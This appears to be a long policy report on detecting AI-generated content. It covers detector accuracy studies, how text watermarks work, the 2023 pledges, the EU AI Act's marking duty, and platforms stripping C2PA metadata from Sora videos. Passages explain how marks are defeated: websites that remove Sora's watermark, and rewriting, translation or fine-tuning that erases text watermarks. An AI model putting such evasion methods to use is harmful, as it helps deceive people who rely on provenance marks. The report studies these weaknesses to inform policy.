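The 97% applies to text that AI wrote in full. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 recognized the AI prose in 81% of cases. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram doesn't count an edit that small as AI assistance, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these documents.

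Nakajima and Mizuno tested an earlier version of Pangram on their rewritten abstracts, in which the findings were human but a model had written every sentence. It wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's as fully human. The share of rewrites it missed also varied by subject, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

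Labels for partly AI-written text are less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled human-written student essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels and less confident judgments as positives too raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Rules that allow some AI help depend on these borderline judgments. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that one such rule cannot currently be enforced.

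A document's format can affect detection as much as the writing does. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed passages from mathematics-heavy papers written before ChatGPT and had 15 language models fill the gaps. Using text extracted from the resulting PDFs, the detector Pangram 4 caught 69% of the ordinary prose and 32% of the proofs by leading models. Extracting text from a PDF scrambles formulas, and Pangram's own evaluation had excluded mathematical prompts.

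Part of the shortfall came from Pangram's cautious threshold. When the researchers lowered it to allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, Pangram caught 87% of the prose and 66% of the proofs. Their own detector, which analyzes an image of the page, caught 93% of the prose and 92% of the proofs. AI-written mathematics is therefore detectable, but someone first had to notice that Pangram did worse on it and build a tool for it.

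Detectors are still weak in languages other than English. On the non-English texts in the web study, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI writing and the open detector caught 36%. A developer that releases a multilingual generator and cites a detector tested in English has promised protection to only some of the people exposed.

### Images, video and voices

Image detectors examine the texture of small patches, the relationship between neighbouring pixels, the balance of the colour channels, and regular patterns that appear when software breaks the image into frequencies. Compression and resizing change the same features. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark by the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes in file quality defeated most open-source detectors. Compression can also make a detector look better than it is. If all the genuine images in a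 test are JPEG files and the fakes are not, the detector can pass by recognizing the file type.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, avoided this by saving every image as a JPEG. They collected 126,600 images from 26 generators from 2025 and 2026 and matched them with as many real ones on similar subjects. Most of the 15 published detectors they tested did little better than guessing, and three caught at most 0.2% of the fakes. After retraining on a small part of the collection, the best existing detectors reached 87% accuracy, and the researchers' own reached 88.5%. But all the retrained detectors scored between about 50% and 70% on two other collections of modern images, so retraining had helped mainly with images from the same collection.

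The results are similar for images that people share online. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on about 21,700 images from X that users had annotated through Community Notes, the site's crowdsourced fact-checking system. Half were AI-generated and half were real photographs with misleading captions. One specialized detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 and 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of another, BFree, fell from 71% to 42%. False positives hardly changed, so a platform that monitored only complaints about wrongly flagged photographs wouldn't have noticed the decline. General-purpose models did better, but the highest overall accuracy was 70%.

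Video detection had shown the same weakness much earlier. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, a public contest that ended in 2020, entrants competed to identify videos with manipulated faces. The best score on the public test was about 83%, but the winning entry scored about 65% on a hidden set of new videos.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, from material that circulated in 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Most of the material came from people who asked TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, to check something suspicious, so the sample contains more difficult cases than a random selection of social media posts would.

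The table gives AUC for the open detectors that did best on the new material, the best results after retraining on part of it, and the best commercial detectors available in December 2024.

| Medium | Open detector on its original tests | Same detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best open detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
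| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The best commercial detectors classified 78% of the videos, 89% of the audio and 82% of the images correctly. The audio figure is probably too high. When the labelling team couldn't trace a recording to its source, it labelled the recording fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels depended partly on the detectors being tested.

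Even after retraining, open audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate when music was playing. Video detectors had trouble when only one of several faces was fake, or when the manipulation affected something other than a face. These results are for the generators and products of 2024, and both have changed since.

### People's own accuracy

Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts would score at least 90% on their material, better than any commercial detector they tested. They base this on how often two members of the labelling team disagreed, which was 6.6% to 9% of the time. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since two people can make the same mistake. The analysts also had more information than the detectors, because they searched for the original footage, read fact-checkers' reports and looked for the full speech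 a clip came from.

People without that training or time do much worse. Chandra and colleagues cite a study across several countries as evidence that people can no longer tell AI-generated media from real media. Without the tool, untrained readers in the GLTR study did little better than guessing at identifying generated text, even though the text came from much weaker generators than today's.

Crowds with access to context may do better. *The Synthetic Media Shift* found that X users were slower to report AI-generated images than other misleading content, but agreed on a verdict sooner once someone had reported one. Some users cited AI detectors in their notes, so this result doesn't purely measure human judgment. The delay matters because the AI images spread disproportionately widely.

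### Detectors for one company's output

A developer can also build a detector just for its own model. It can generate unlimited examples and knows every setting that users can change. Nakajima and Mizuno needed only about 3,200 rewrites from a model version to train a detector for it, so a developer could have a good detector ready on release day, while others can't start until the model comes out.

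In May 2024 OpenAI reported that a classifier for its image generator DALL·E 3 caught about 98% of that model's images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. But it flagged only 5% to 10% of images made by other companies' generators. ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning, offers a classifier that estimates whether a recording came from its own system.

When a developer's detector flags content as coming from its own model, the company can look for the account responsible. A negative result, like a missing watermark, is weak evidence that content is not AI-generated, because another developer's model may have made it. A bank checking a suspicious call would have to consult every developer's detector, and some developers have none. Each additional detector would also add false alarms, as with the 23 text detectors.

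A detector may identify text as AI-generated but attribute it to the wrong company. Desai and colleagues asked language models to name the developer behind a text, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the eight other developers, the best models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook the writing of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. If one company trains its model on another's output, the companies' detectors may not reliably distinguish the two models' text.

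A lab that defends a release by promising a detector can most easily deliver this kind of detector. It can cover the harm that the lab's own hosted model adds, which is the harm the lab is responsible for. It gives much weaker protection once the weights are public, because users can then fine-tune the model, as the GPT-2 tests showed.

### How much error each use tolerates

Punishing someone on the basis of a detector requires an extremely low false positive rate. In 2024, Dugan and colleagues opposed any disciplinary use of detectors. The best detectors are now far more accurate, and institutions act on their results. In 2026, the AI conference NeurIPS screened its position paper track with Pangram and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. At Pangram's measured false positive rate on abstracts, 1 in 5,000, so few submissions would probably produce no false accusations.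 The same rate across the 52 million essays in the earlier example would produce about 10,000, so a university still needs a way for students to appeal.

Content moderation involves more items, most of them genuine. Suppose people post a million images a day and 1% are AI-generated. GPT-5-mini, the most accurate model in the Community Notes test, caught 55% of AI images and wrongly flagged 15% of real ones. At those rates, it would catch 5,500 AI images a day and flag about 149,000 real ones. No platform could remove everything the model flagged, and few could have people review it all. The flags would be more useful for ranking images that users had already reported, or for comparing many posts by one account.

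Detection is more promising for text. On a million documents with the same mix, a detector with a 97% detection rate and a 0.01% false positive rate would catch 9,700 AI-generated documents and wrongly flag 99 human-written ones. At that accuracy, cost is a bigger obstacle than errors. Checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words cost $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, so checking a million a day would cost between $27,000 and $376,000 daily. Most posts are shorter and would be cheaper to check, but short texts are harder to judge.

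A platform also has to decide what to do with text correctly flagged as AI-written. Dugan and colleagues argue that detecting harmful content matters more than detecting machine authorship, since much generated text is legitimate. Their argument has grown stronger as AI writing has spread. Huang and colleagues estimate that AI wrote 23% of the prose passages in mathematics papers posted in August 2026. A filter that removed all AI text would mostly remove honest work. People determined to cause harm can also try to evade detection, so a detector's accuracy on ordinary content overstates its protection against them.

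Detectors can make more errors and still be useful in forensic work, because an investigator examines a few items closely and treats the detector's score as one clue among several. Chandra and colleagues' labelling team worked this way and never called a recording fake on a detector's score alone. A detector that is right four times in five can help a journalist decide which of ten clips to investigate first, but it is too unreliable for someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice and has to decide within a minute whether to send money.

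Estimating how much content is AI-generated is the use of a detector that tolerates the most error, if the error rates are known. If a detector flags a share f of all items, the true share of AI items is (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. OpenAI's withdrawn classifier would have flagged 124 of the school's 1,000 essays. The formula gives (0.124 − 0.09) / (0.26 − 0.09) = 0.2, which is the correct share, even though most of the flags would have been wrong. The false positive rate is fairly easy to measure on documents from before ChatGPT. The true positive rate is harder to measure because it changes with the models people use. If students had switched to a model whose essays the classifier caught only 15% of the time, the classifier would have flagged 102 essays, and the school, still assuming a 26% true positive rate, would have estimated the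 share of AI essays at 7% instead of 20%.

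## Promised watermarks, from pledge to legal duty

A developer can put the same watermark in every new model, whereas the accidental traces that detectors look for keep changing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, devised a watermark for language models in autumn 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. OpenAI first announced a watermark for ChatGPT's text in October 2026, after the European Union had made marking compulsory, and only for users in the EU.

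### How a text watermark works

A language model normally draws each token at random, according to the probabilities it gives the candidates. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could be "overcast" or "grey", and few readers would care which. A watermark replaces the random draw with one that depends on a secret key. Aaronson's version works like this:

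1. For each candidate token, the software scrambles together the key, the few tokens before it and the candidate itself. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key.
2. The software raises each number to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that candidate, and writes the candidate with the highest result.
3. To test a text later, the detector uses the key to recompute the number for every token in it. An unusually high average indicates the watermark.

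Suppose the key gives 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.84 for "grey". If the model gives each word a probability of 50%, the results are 0.31² ≈ 0.10 and 0.84² ≈ 0.71, so it writes "grey". If it gives "overcast" a probability of 90%, the results are about 0.27 and 0.17, so it writes "overcast". Across many different sentences, each word is chosen exactly as often as in an ordinary random draw. The calculation has to include the preceding tokens. Otherwise, as *Let's Build Intuition for Watermarking* points out, the key might give "banana" a low number everywhere, and users would notice.

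Someone writing without the key hits high and low numbers equally often, so human text averages about 0.5. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, it takes the one with the higher number, and the higher of two random numbers averages two-thirds. If half the tokens in a passage came from such choices and the rest from no choice at all, the average would be about 0.583. In a 200-token passage, human writing would score that high by luck about once in 45,000 times. In a 50-token passage, it would do so about once in 50 times. (Aaronson's own detector gives extra weight to numbers close to 1, but the principle is the same.)

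Aaronson explains in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that the detector needs only the text and the key. It can therefore test an excerpt pasted into an essay without the user's prompt or the model's probabilities.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method in which candidate words compete in a knockout tournament decided by keyed numbers. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) describes a different design, in which the key splits the possible words into two groups and the software nudges the model towards one of them. Such watermarks exist and do make the model favour some words, but Anthropic explained the next day that its method changes only the source of the randomness used to choose words.

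A text watermark can carry a signal only where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only word that fits is "Mathematica", so that word carries no signal. Anthropic expects a weaker mark in computer code for the same reason, though Aaronson thinks most code leaves plenty of freedom in variable names and spacing. Heavy rewriting or translation can remove the mark by replacing the words that carry it. Aaronson also cites a theoretical result suggesting that, under plausible assumptions, no text watermark can be foolproof.

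Images and recordings have more room for a hidden watermark. Software can slightly change many of a picture's millions of pixels without any visible effect, so the watermark can be part of the image itself and survive some editing. Audio watermarks use changes too small to hear. OpenAI uses both a watermark and provenance metadata on its images, so that the watermark may still identify a picture after the metadata is lost.

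### The 2023 pledges

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to develop ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content came from AI, using provenance data, watermarks or both. This commitment set no deadline or minimum accuracy, and it did not cover text, although ChatGPT was by then the best-known generative AI product. The companies intended their commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

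President Biden's October 2023 executive order called for watermarking and directed the Commerce Department to help develop national standards, according to Knowledge at Wharton. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving no federal standard to back the companies' promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by then. OpenAI did best, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The scores cover all eight commitments. They rely on what companies disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have scored badly.

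*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Many of the 50 came from companies that had never made the pledge, so the result is better evidence that the pledge covered little of the market than that companies broke it.

Google did the most to fulfil the pledge. It introduced SynthID for images in August 2023, a month after the pledge, and later extended it to audio, video and text. By October 2024 the text version was running in the Gemini chatbot. *Watermarking text in LLM outputs* quotes Google calling this the first large-scale deployment of its kind. Google had tested the effect on quality by watermarking part of Gemini's traffic and comparing users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and found no statistically significant difference.

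The 2023 pledge didn't require the text watermark, and no law did yet. Google tightly restricted who could check for it. Aaronson writes that this made it of limited use to academics, who had been begging him for a way to tell whether students were using AI to cheat.

OpenAI's progress on images was slower. It began attaching C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024 but added a watermark only in May 2026, when it adopted Google's SynthID. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a public tool for checking images at the same time, and the company extended both the watermark and the tool to audio that July. OpenAI eventually did roughly what it had promised for images and audio, including giving outsiders a way to check them.

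### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

Aaronson's colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested the text watermark at OpenAI, but the company's leaders decided against using it. The public instead got the short-lived classifier of 2023.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had been holding back a watermarking tool for nearly two years. Internal documents put it at 99.9% effective, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool*. That figure matches the minimum accuracy OpenAI said in 2019 that a practical detector of GPT-2 text would need.

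The figure means little without the length of the passages and the false positive rate. In the worked example above, a detector set to flag 1% of human texts would catch about 97% of watermarked passages that are 200 tokens long and more than 99.9% of those that are 400 tokens long. Testing a watermark on long, unedited passages can make it look nearly perfect.

OpenAI confirmed that the tool existed and called it "technically promising". It said it was holding the tool back mainly because bad actors could get around it and because it might disproportionately affect some groups, such as people who don't speak English. Another worry was that if too many people could use the detector, somebody would work out how the watermark worked.

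Critics thought OpenAI's reasons were commercial. Gizmodo reported that the company feared close to a third of its users would dislike the watermark. Aaronson, who was there, says its leaders worried mostly that customers would leave for a competitor that didn't watermark. Supporters inside the company had argued that the tool would greatly help teachers.

The stated reasons have some substance. A watermark detector doesn't flag a foreign student's plain style as machine-written, as some classifiers do, because its score depends on the key and not on how the text reads. But a student who writes an essay and has ChatGPT improve the English could still get a positive result, and a teacher might treat that as cheating. The argument about circumvention is weaker because the teachers' problem was mainly students who hand in ChatGPT's answers unchanged, though it is a good reason not to rely on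 a watermark against a propaganda agency.

Fear of losing customers explains the delay better, and that fear was reasonable. When Anthropic announced its watermark in 2026, the technology blogger John Gruber objected that a detectable signal would very likely affect the meaning of the prose. Aaronson answered that the model had always picked one version at random from a huge number of equally good ones. He was right, but a company would still rather not have that argument with its customers while its competitors avoid it.

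### A legal duty in Europe

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. The maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

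Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. The EU added this grace period in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and it covered most of the chatbots and image generators in use last summer (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

The law does not specify what "effective" or "robust" means for a particular kind of content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by six independent experts and published on 10 June 2026, is mainly meant to do that. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the law by following the code. Its two sections cover marking by providers and the labels that publishers and other users of AI must put on deepfakes and some text.

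About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, ElevenLabs or DeepSeek. The law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU, but they will have to prove compliance another way.

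The code requires more than the 2023 pledge did. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, signatories must preserve metadata marks they find in uploaded material, and their terms must forbid users from deliberately removing such marks. Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally free of charge. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text separately, as one of the less reliable mechanisms.

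Every developer has its own key, and so its own detector. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) had already identified interoperability as the least explored of the Act's four criteria. Under the final code, providers have until 2 February 2027 to solve this problem. Freshfields, another law firm, lists options including a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content, and a shared detector run by a group of signatories.

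### Claude's watermark

Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026. It said it did so worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. All new models carry the watermark from launch, on Anthropic's own services and on those of its cloud partners. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user.

A positive result means only that Claude probably helped write or edit the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned press officers that a release written by a person could carry an AI signature even if Claude only tidied it up. Stan similarly complains that Anthropic marks grammar corrections, which the law exempts.

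Both concerns are probably overstated for proofreading. Claude can mark only the words it chooses, and a handful of corrected commas and verbs may not be enough to trigger the detector. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a speech written by a person and translated by Claude carries the full watermark.

Anthropic has not said what share of watermarked passages its detector catches, or how often it wrongly flags human writing. Few outsiders can measure these rates. Aaronson understood in August that anyone would be able to use the detector, but Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations, such as regulators, police forces, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational institutions. Businesses that need to check their own Claude output for legal reasons can also apply. Anyone can use a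 free tool to read the C2PA metadata on files Claude makes.

### ChatGPT's watermark

OpenAI said on 5 October that it would add a watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who build on its models through the API can turn the watermark on for certain models anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

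The company calls its method textGrain and reports that it did at least as well in its tests as the alternatives, including SynthID-Text. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), with a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the writer has less choice of words.

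If every passage carried the same signal per token, a detector that catches 80% of watermarked passages at 200 tokens should catch about 98% at 400. The lower figure suggests that some passages carry very little signal however long they are.

In the earlier example of a school with 1,000 essays, 200 of them by AI, a detector with the 400-token rates would catch 190 AI essays and wrongly flag 8 human ones. The 2023 classifier would have caught 52 and wrongly flagged 72. The first figures assume that every student who cheated used a watermarked version of ChatGPT and handed in the text unchanged.

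But ordinary detectors have improved even more, and the best now catches 97% of fully AI-written documents at a false positive rate of about one in 10,000. If OpenAI tightened its threshold to match that rate, it would catch only about 60% of 400-token passages, according to a rough calculation that assumes the scores follow a bell curve. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tests used different texts. Still, OpenAI held back a tool that would have been far better than anything else available in 2023, and teachers had a better alternative by the time it released one.

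A watermark still has the advantage of working across new models. Its false positive rate can also be calculated from the mathematics of the key, so nobody has to re-estimate it for each new style of writing.

OpenAI restricts access to its detector more than Anthropic does. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply, and OpenAI decides case by case. It has kept the tool off the public web because it could miss watermarks or return false positives, though anyone may use its detectors for images and audio.

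| Company | Text watermark on by default | Who may use the text detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's text models, in use by October 2024 | A restricted group |
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models worldwide, from August 2026 | Eligible organisations, and businesses checking their own output |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, announced October 2026 | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

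Ball calls this arrangement "Machine-Only Transparency". Someone who receives a marked image or text from a friend learns nothing from the mark, even if the developer has fully complied with the law. There is a case for restricting access to the detector, since free access would help attackers evade it, as OpenAI conceded about its GPT-2 detector, and might teach them to forge the watermark on someone else's writing. The companies have chosen to protect their text watermarks by keeping the detectors from most of the people who might have used them.

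### The December deadline

It is not clear whether the main providers met the 2 December deadline. Jarovsky reported that day that the grace period had expired, but did not say who had complied.

In November, Anthropic's list of supported models showed text watermarks and file metadata for nearly all of them. But Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, all released before August, each had only one of the three kinds of marking the company tracks. Sonnet 4.6 had the watermark, but it was unreliable when a customer changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

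OpenAI was further from finishing. On 6 November, a month after the announcement, TIMEWELL (2026) still described its ChatGPT watermark as rolling out. Outsiders would find even a completed rollout hard to confirm, because they would need access to the detector.

### Marking laws elsewhere

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer the public a free detection tool, but it doesn't cover text. Aaronson had hoped California would stop companies from waiting for one another, and he doesn't know why legislators exempted text. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text. They require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in file metadata, but only encourage embedded watermarks. A visible label helps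 ordinary readers in a way that Article 50(2) does not, but it is easy to delete, and text copied out of a file loses the metadata.

### How much the law changed

For images and audio, the 2023 pledge may have made some difference. Google and OpenAI both acted long before any law applied to them, although the EU was already negotiating the AI Act when they made the pledge, so they could foresee regulation.

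For text, the evidence suggests that companies adopted watermarks because of the law. Anthropic writes that it introduced its watermark to comply with the Act. OpenAI had a working method by the end of 2022 but chose not to use it, and it still has the doubts it expressed in 2024 about circumvention and people misreading the results. The main change since then is that its competitors in Europe must also watermark, so customers who dislike watermarks have fewer alternatives. Even stronger evidence is that OpenAI turns its watermark on by default only in the EU.

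Google is the exception. It watermarked Gemini's text even though no law required it, and apparently didn't lose users by doing so, which suggests that OpenAI could have done the same. This may have been easier for Google because far fewer people relied on Gemini to write their homework.

The law could compel a company to add a watermark, but it could not make the watermark more reliable than the technology allows, a limit reflected in the phrase "technically feasible." Article 50 also came late, taking effect three years and eight months after ChatGPT's public release. An EU-only watermark also does little about text that enters the EU from outside. A covert operation that uses ChatGPT in Moscow or Tehran to write posts for readers in Berlin gets unmarked text by default.

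## Whether platforms and companies act on the marks

A mark on an AI video helps viewers only if several companies and people handle it correctly. The video passes through six steps on its way to a viewer:

1. The generator adds a mark, such as C2PA metadata or a hidden watermark.
2. Someone uploads the video to a social platform with the mark intact.
3. The platform keeps the mark when it processes the file.
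4. The platform's software reads the mark.
5. The platform shows a label.
6. The viewer notices the label and understands it.

The generator's developer controls only the first step. A platform can also read the metadata on upload and then discard it. Viewers may still see a label, but anyone who downloads the clip and reposts it elsewhere passes on a file without the metadata. Sora, the video generator that OpenAI launched, expanded and closed within seventeen months, shows how each step can fail.

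### What OpenAI promised for Sora

OpenAI previewed Sora in February 2024, when only safety testers and some artists, designers and filmmakers could use it. The company wrote in its announcement, *Sora*, that it was building a classifier to recognise the model's videos and planned to add C2PA metadata if it put the model into a product.

OpenAI kept the second promise when it released Sora to paying ChatGPT users that December. According to *Sora is here* (2024), every video had C2PA metadata and, by default, a visible watermark. OpenAI offered no public classifier, but it had an internal search tool to help check whether a clip came from Sora. It also said it was releasing the technology "to give society time to explore its possibilities and co-develop norms and safeguards". It was therefore relying on others to help develop some of the safeguards after the release.

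Sora 2 followed on 30 September 2025, with sound, more realistic video and a social app. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised a visible watermark and C2PA metadata on every video, and internal tools that could trace clips back to Sora "with high accuracy". Users could decide who could use their likeness in a video, and OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who hadn't opted in.

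OpenAI's *Sora 2* system card limited the marks to the company's own products. The version for outside software developers added neither the watermark nor the metadata, and subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without the watermark.

### What happened to Sora's marks

Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, at least half a dozen websites offered to remove the visible watermark from its videos. 404 Media tried three of them for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the watermark within seconds. One unwatermarked copy of an AI-generated video in which a woman proposes to a stranger on a train got almost 5 million likes on TikTok.

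Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that the removal of the watermarks was predictable, because people had done the same to earlier models within hours of their release. He thought OpenAI was fairly good at adding safeguards, but expected someone else to release a similar model without them. Farid still wanted companies to use watermarks, which stop people who make no effort to remove them.

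The metadata may not have been on every video either. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports finding none on videos downloaded with the visible watermark, but finding it on a video downloaded without the watermark through the $200-a-month plan. If this was generally true, removing the visible watermark from an ordinary download left a file with no public mark. However, this was one user's test on one type of computer, and The Washington Post found the metadata on the Sora clip it used in a test the same month.

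The visible watermark at least helped software that looked for it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked chatbots about fake videos made with Sora. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, ChatGPT missed only 7.5% of the fakes that still had the watermark. Grok missed 30% of them and attributed one to "Sora News", a news organisation that doesn't exist.

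By March 2026 OpenAI had weakened its promise. Six months earlier it had written that "all outputs" carried a visible watermark, but in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) it wrote that "many outputs" did. It was also letting users make videos from photographs of real people if they attested that those people had consented, though it said these videos would always have a watermark when shared.

The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus on business products, not to misuse. The app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the developers' version.

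Sora videos are still in circulation, and OpenAI's public checking tool doesn't cover video. Someone who finds an old Sora clip can look for C2PA metadata, which a platform may have removed, but can't use OpenAI's internal search tool. OpenAI has said it will permanently delete users' Sora data. If the search tool works by comparing a clip with stored copies, deleting them could leave even OpenAI less able to trace the videos.

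### Generators that add no mark

Sora's output was better marked than that of most generators. For *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, three researchers at Maastricht University made at least two images with each of 50 widely used image generators. They used one harmless prompt ("A PhD student") and one that asked for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, the code and the companies' documentation for marks.

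The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Twelve used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Google's Gemini used both. Of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products, eight marked their images. Only 11 of the other 40 systems did, and most of those were apps and websites built on somebody else's model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had added watermarks to some of their models, but the researchers couldn't find them in many of the apps that used those models.

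Visible labels were rarer. Nine systems added one, but five of these let users remove it by ticking a box or paying, so only four (8%) always showed it. The researchers may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret, and the results are from before the EU's marking law applied.

### What platforms do with an uploaded file

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it had C2PA metadata naming OpenAI, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the metadata or gave users no way to see it. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to click through to the description to see its notice, "Altered or synthetic content".

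Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind C2PA. TikTok and Microsoft's LinkedIn said in 2024 that they would use the standard to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest promised labels only for images. Google told the Post that adoption would take time and work was continuing. Most of the other companies didn't comment.

The Post uploaded only one clip, so its test can't show how often each platform fails. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%, and Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

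Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute the results and described labelling as a work in progress. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms do read the metadata, but some use it only internally. In those cases the platform knows that a video is AI-generated but doesn't tell the viewer.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table combines results from Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* with explanations from IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026).

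| Platform | Share labelled | What it recognised or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read C2PA, but not the older metadata format that Meta used |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read both formats, but not Google's version of C2PA |
| YouTube | About 50% | Labelled everything from OpenAI, but missed Meta's metadata |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's metadata |
| Instagram | 14% of images | Apparently read the older format, but not C2PA |

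LinkedIn and Pinterest got the same score for different reasons. Each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which would give a score of 67% if the test files were evenly divided. The gaps came from incompatible formats and had little to do with how hard AI content is to detect. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both formats. It maintains the older one, so it has an interest in this advice, but following it would have closed several of the gaps in the table with little effort. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lacked only the will.

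Between the two audits, every platform except Instagram increased the share of content it labelled, and Google attached C2PA metadata more consistently. By the second audit, YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled all the OpenAI content. But Sora's app closed the month after the second audit, before TikTok or Instagram did the same.

### Checking a file yourself

A public detector lets viewers check a suspicious file even if the platform ignores the mark. In August 2026, after California and the EU had begun to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies with large AI products. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Only one of the six existing detectors recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

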